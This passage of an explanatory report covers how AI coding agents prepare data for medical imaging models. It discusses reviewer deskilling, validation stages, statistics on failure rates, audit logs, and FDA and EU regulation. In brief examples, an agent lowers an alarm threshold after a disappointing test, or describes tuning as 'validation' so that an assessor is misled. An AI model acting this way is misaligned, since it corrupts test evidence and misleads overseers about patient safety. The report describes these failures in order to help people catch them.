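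No study appears to have compared approving each command with checking the results on an imaging pipeline. For ordinary code, though, approving each command seems the weaker choice, because the reviewer sees the command before it runs and most of these errors are visible only in the result. Fixed rules and a review of well-chosen finished scans are more likely to reveal them.

### Whether reviewers keep their skills

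Reviewing an agent's work takes much the same knowledge as doing the work. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. If people stop writing converters and splitting data themselves, they may gradually become worse at checking an agent's work.

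The main clinical evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun routinely using an AI tool to point out polyps. The study included only examinations done without the tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. It also can't show whether the loss lasts.

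The evidence that people who review agents' data work lose their own skills is only anecdotal. Dissanayake and colleagues quote a regular AI user who said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. Kantor suggests that medicine may now be at "peak oversight", since today's clinicians trained before AI was everywhere, while their successors may have to supervise work they have never learned to do. This is a prediction, and training could change in response. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane argues that residents should learn where a model came from, how it fails in local patients and how it affects their own perception.

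Sánchez proposes testing clinicians regularly without AI. A hospital could do the same for its data staff by having them convert and split a small dataset by hand once or twice a year. Their version would also provide an independent check on the agent's output.

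## Validation and legal duties before clinical use

Reviewers who check an agent's tables and scans can't tell how well the finished model will do on patients from another hospital, so the developer has to measure that before doctors rely on the model. Muneer, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *From task-specific AI to multimodal foundation models in PET/CT*, recommend first testing the model on outside data, then running it silently alongside normal care, letting doctors use it in a study, measuring its effect on patients, and monitoring it from then on. Few models have got that far, and most of the evidence in their review came from stored data and had a narrow scope, such as one disease or one hospital.

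| Stage | Errors it can reveal | Errors that can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| External test on raw files with independent labels | Patient overlap, a shortcut specific to one hospital, a wrong label table | A shortcut that all the hospitals share, such as chest drains |
| Results by subgroup and scanner | A missing intercept in one scanner's files, poor results in children | A problem in a group that is very small or that nobody recorded |
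| Silent trial | The wrong series, late information, a mismatch between training and live conversion | Doctors' reactions to the model |
| Study of doctors using the model | Automation bias, ignored alarms | Rare failures |
| Monitoring | Changes in scanners, patients or disease | An error that also affects the monitoring figures |

### A frozen model and outside data

The developer first freezes the model by saving one version of its parameters, the code that prepares the scans, and the threshold for raising an alarm. If the agent lowers the threshold after a disappointing test, the result is a new version that needs new test patients, because the first patients' results influenced it.

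The US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the most detailed official description of validation evidence in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The FDA wants test data that developers could not access and that generally come from different hospitals than the training data. It suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. It also asks companies to report results by sex, age, race, disease, hospital and equipment, and to explain any difference between the version they tested and the one they release.

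Developers use "validation" to mean tuning, but the FDA uses it to mean testing the finished device and asks companies to do the same. An agent drafting the paperwork could describe tuning on 500 patients as validation, and an assessor might mistake this for an independent test.

Radiology AI often performs worse on external data. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which performance dropped by up to 24 percent in external tests. Harder cases can explain part of such a drop, but data leakage and shortcuts also cause such drops.

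An external test loses much of its value if the agent's code processes the outside images. Suppose a second hospital sends skin images with the same mix as in the earlier example, and the agent applies the label table that lists metastases as benign. The model's reported sensitivity is again 100 percent, and the developer can present this as an external result. If dermatologists at the second hospital label the images instead, the reported sensitivity drops to the true value of 75 percent.

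Cleaning the test data can distort the test in the same way. According to the FDA draft, test data should receive only the processing that matches real use. An agent could therefore delete blurred scans from the test set only if the device also refuses blurred scans in real use.

### No failures in 300 cases

Suppose the frozen model handles 300 outside patients without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

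(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1 percent. Under the statistical "rule of three", the upper limit on the rate after n cases without a failure is roughly 3/n. In a hospital group that scans 20,000 such patients a year, a 1 percent rate would mean 200 failures annually.

The limit is much higher for subgroups. If 30 of the 300 patients came from one scanner, the failure rate on that scanner could be almost 10 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases.

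The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that the test detects every failure. The test may miss failures if its reference labels came from the agent's label table.

### Silent trials and monitoring

In a silent trial, the frozen model runs on new patients' data as they arrive, while doctors treat them as usual and don't see its output. The model must handle whatever data the hospital's systems send. Stogiannos and colleagues list rotated images, patient movement, foreign objects and complicated findings after surgery among the problems that may first appear at this stage.

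A silent trial makes it obvious when a model relies on information that is recorded too late to use. Length of stay, for example, is still blank on the day of admission, so a model that depends on it either stops working or does much worse.

The trial can also reveal a mirrored conversion if someone views the masks over the original scans. If the live system uses the agent's faulty converter, the masks appear on the wrong side of the patient. If it has its own, correct converter, the model receives scans that are mirrored relative to its training data, and its masks may get worse.

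For a model that judges whether a kidney tumour is malignant, the reference is usually the pathology result, which arrives days or weeks later and only for patients who have surgery or a biopsy. Cancers that both the doctors and the model mistake for harmless tumours may go uncounted for years.

Doctors then have to use the model in a study, because a silent trial can't show whether they follow the model when it is wrong. According to the FDA draft, the main evidence for tools that help doctors read images is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the tool.

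A model that passes all of this can still get worse, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. Stogiannos and colleagues found that experts recommend regular checks by both hospitals and vendors, but that vendors don't always carry them out.

Monitoring by results is slow. Suppose the model's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent. With 36 confirmed cancers, the standard error of a sensitivity of 90 percent is

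√(0.9 × 0.1 / 36) = 0.05,

so a fall of 10 points is two standard errors, just enough to stand out from chance. A hospital that confirms three kidney cancers a month needs a year to collect 36. It makes sense to monitor the inputs as well, because a program can check voxel spacing, intensity range and the share of scans the model flags every day. A sudden change after a scanner update is a reason to look at some scans, even if nobody yet knows the diagnoses.

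### The record an assessor needs

An assessor can ask a data scientist why they excluded a scan, but an agent's session ends with the project, and a new session's answer to the same question may be a plausible guess. The software therefore has to record the reason for each exclusion while the agent works.

| Record | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|
| A version number and checksum for each dataset, with the exclusions, label table and split | Which patients and labels went into the model |
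| The code, software versions and random seeds | Whether the code rebuilds the same model |
| The language model's exact version and settings | Which agent did the work |
| Prompts, standing instructions and tool results | What the agent knew and what people had asked for |
| Rejected attempts and their scores | How many versions competed, and whether any saw the test set |
| Approvals, with name, date and file version | Who accepted the label table, and whether it changed afterwards |

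The FDA draft already calls for several of these items, including version control of datasets and an account of which data were used for which purpose. It also calls for a description detailed enough for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model.

People tend to discard rejected attempts, but an assessor needs them to judge how much of the winning score is due to luck. A complete log can contain patient data, so the hospital has to protect it as it does the scans.

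Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* and concluded that agents' multi-step work and use of outside tools may make it harder to trace a result to its origin and decide who is responsible for it. Only 12 of the sources concerned agents under the review's strict definition, so this is more a well-founded concern than a measured effect.

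### When the language model changes

The trained kidney model is a file, and if nobody alters it or the software around it, the same scan should produce practically the same mask five years from now. The agent that built it usually depends on a language model hosted by an outside company, which can update or retire the model, change its hidden instructions, or reassign an old model name to a newer version. Even without such changes, the agent writes different code on each new run.

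Running the saved code on the saved data should rebuild nearly the same kidney model, but giving the old prompts to the agent a year later may produce a different label table. If the hospital wants to retrain the model after buying a scanner, it can rerun the saved code with the new scans added, or let the current agent start afresh and test the result as a new model. A hospital that uses an open-weight language model can also archive a copy, which removes one source of change.

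In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, an opinion piece without new data, Dinc and Ardic argue that unsupervised adaptation during clinical use can make an agent's results harder to reproduce and responsibility harder to assign. They want logs and update rules set in advance.

### United States law

In the US, software that analyses medical images for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The manufacturer usually has to show the FDA that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. New or riskier types of device need more evidence.

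The law regulates development mainly through the manufacturer's quality system, which is its documented procedures for design, testing and changes. Since February 2026, US rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality standard that requires companies to validate the software they use in their quality system in proportion to its risk. This requirement seems to cover a coding agent that prepares test data. But the standard dates from 2016, and it is unclear how a company should validate an agent whose language model keeps changing.

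The FDA's 2025 guidance on AI devices is still a draft, and even final guidance contains recommendations, not binding rules. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency aims to finalise the draft and to draft guidance on generative AI within 12 months.

Under the FDA's final guidance on later changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes planned changes in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each change it covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan for the kidney model could allow retraining on scans from new machines if the retrained model reaches a minimum score on a fixed test. An agent could do the retraining. Extending the model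 from adults to children would probably fall outside the plan and need a new application.

The FDA has so far published only questions about agents, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released in August 2026. The paper proposes no policy and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that some agents may count as devices and others not, depending on what they do. The FDA proposes no separate framework for agents but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight. According to another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2026), the FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes in an outside company's model.

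These questions concern products that contain generative AI. After the paper's release, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way. The ordinary device rules appear to apply to a kidney model with fixed parameters, because being built by an agent doesn't make the model generative AI.

### European Union law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, the lower of two medium-risk classes. Before selling it, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments designate to assess devices. The regulation also requires a quality system, a clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale.

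The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes devices that need such a certificate. Article 10 covers where development data came from and how the developer labelled and cleaned them, and it requires datasets to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These duties apply to the manufacturer even if an agent did all the labelling.

Article 14 requires human oversight of the finished system. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The article doesn't require anyone to supervise the coding agent that built the system, though a manufacturer may find it hard to meet Article 10 without that supervision.

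Neither article applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July and postponed the start date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, expects a single assessment to cover both the AI Act and EU medical device law.

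A hospital that builds a device for its own patients can use an exemption in Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation. It then does not need a notified body, but the device must still meet the regulation's relevant safety and performance requirements. The hospital must also have a suitable quality system, review experience from clinical use, publish a declaration, and justify why no equivalent product on the market adequately meets its patients' needs. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

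A hospital could let an agent build a kidney model under this exemption, but it could not simply pass the model on to a neighbouring hospital. Hospitals that train a model jointly would need to check this condition carefully. The AI Act's high-risk duties would also seem not to apply to a device made this way, since they depend on the device needing an outside assessment, and the exemption removes that need. The hospital would then be the main judge of its agent's work. The US has no direct counterpart to this exemption, and it is less clear how far US device rules cover software that a hospital writes for its own use.

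Research follows different rules as long as the results don't affect care. The AI Act excludes systems built solely for scientific research. It also excludes development work before a product enters use, except for testing in real-world conditions. A silent trial still uses real patients' data, so it normally needs an ethics review. Once doctors see the output, the study may count as a clinical investigation of a device, which has its own consent and safety rules in both the US and the EU.

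### Privacy duties and responsibility for errors

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, already applies to the hospital's scans during development. If the hospital sends identifiable data to an outside company's language model, it generally needs a contract that requires the company to protect the data, and for most purposes it may share only the minimum necessary. HIPAA's simplest de-identification method removes all dates except the year, which would prevent a check that scans were taken before surgery. A "limited data set" may keep the dates, but HIPAA still protects it, and the recipient must sign an agreement.

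In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as a special category that needs a specific legal ground. Labeling the data with a neutral patient code doesn't make them anonymous for a hospital that holds the key linking codes to patients. The hospital also needs a contract with any company that processes the data on its behalf, and further safeguards if the data leave the EU for a country whose data protection the EU hasn't approved.

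An agent can't be sued, so a person or organisation has to answer for its errors. In the US, a harmed patient might sue the manufacturer over a defective product, or the doctor and hospital over negligent care. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* describes liability for harm from adaptive algorithms as unresolved. Liability is simpler for a frozen model, because everyone can establish which version produced the result.

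The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. The directive also counts anyone who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a hospital that builds its own model could be liable. It is less certain whether the company that makes the coding agent shares the liability, because the agent is a tool used in development and not a component of the finished model.

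A signed approval helps establish who decided what. If a dermatologist approved a label table that listed metastases as benign, the hospital can't blame the error on the agent alone.

### Whether agents need new rules

MedTech Europe, an industry association, argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that device law is enough, because the risk of medical AI is inseparable from the device and a separate assessment of the AI would repeat work without making patients safer. It wanted lawmakers to move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act, under which few of the Act's articles apply directly (Osborne Clarke, 2026). The July amendment did not move them. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the Commission has a further proposal to make device law the main framework. The Council of the EU (2026) reported that Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027. Manufacturers clearly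 benefit from having fewer rules, but their argument about duplication is reasonable for companies that already document their data well.

Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* describes Eric Bressman's proposal to license and supervise generative AI as if it were a clinician. Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter consider this especially important for systems that set their own goals and act without human supervision. Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025) treat current regulation as an obstacle in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*. In the US, the FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

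Licensing is better suited to agents that treat patients than to agents that build models. An examination could show that a coding agent usually matches labels well, but a hospital needs to know whether a particular label table is right. The licence would also need renewal whenever the language model changed. For a frozen model, device law already requires most of the right evidence, but assessors may accept an external test without asking whose code prepared the scans. Requiring tests to start from raw files would address this without a new type of approval.

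The case for new rules is stronger if an agent keeps retraining a model in use or acts on patients directly. A change control plan covers only changes foreseen in advance, so it would not cover changes an agent makes in response to unforeseen problems, which is the main reason to use one. According to Covington, the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for strong monitoring afterwards. A hospital with three confirmed cancers a month would need a year to notice a 10-point fall in sensitivity, and the agent might have replaced the model several times by then. The FDA's approach would work better if hospitals using the same version of the model pooled their results.
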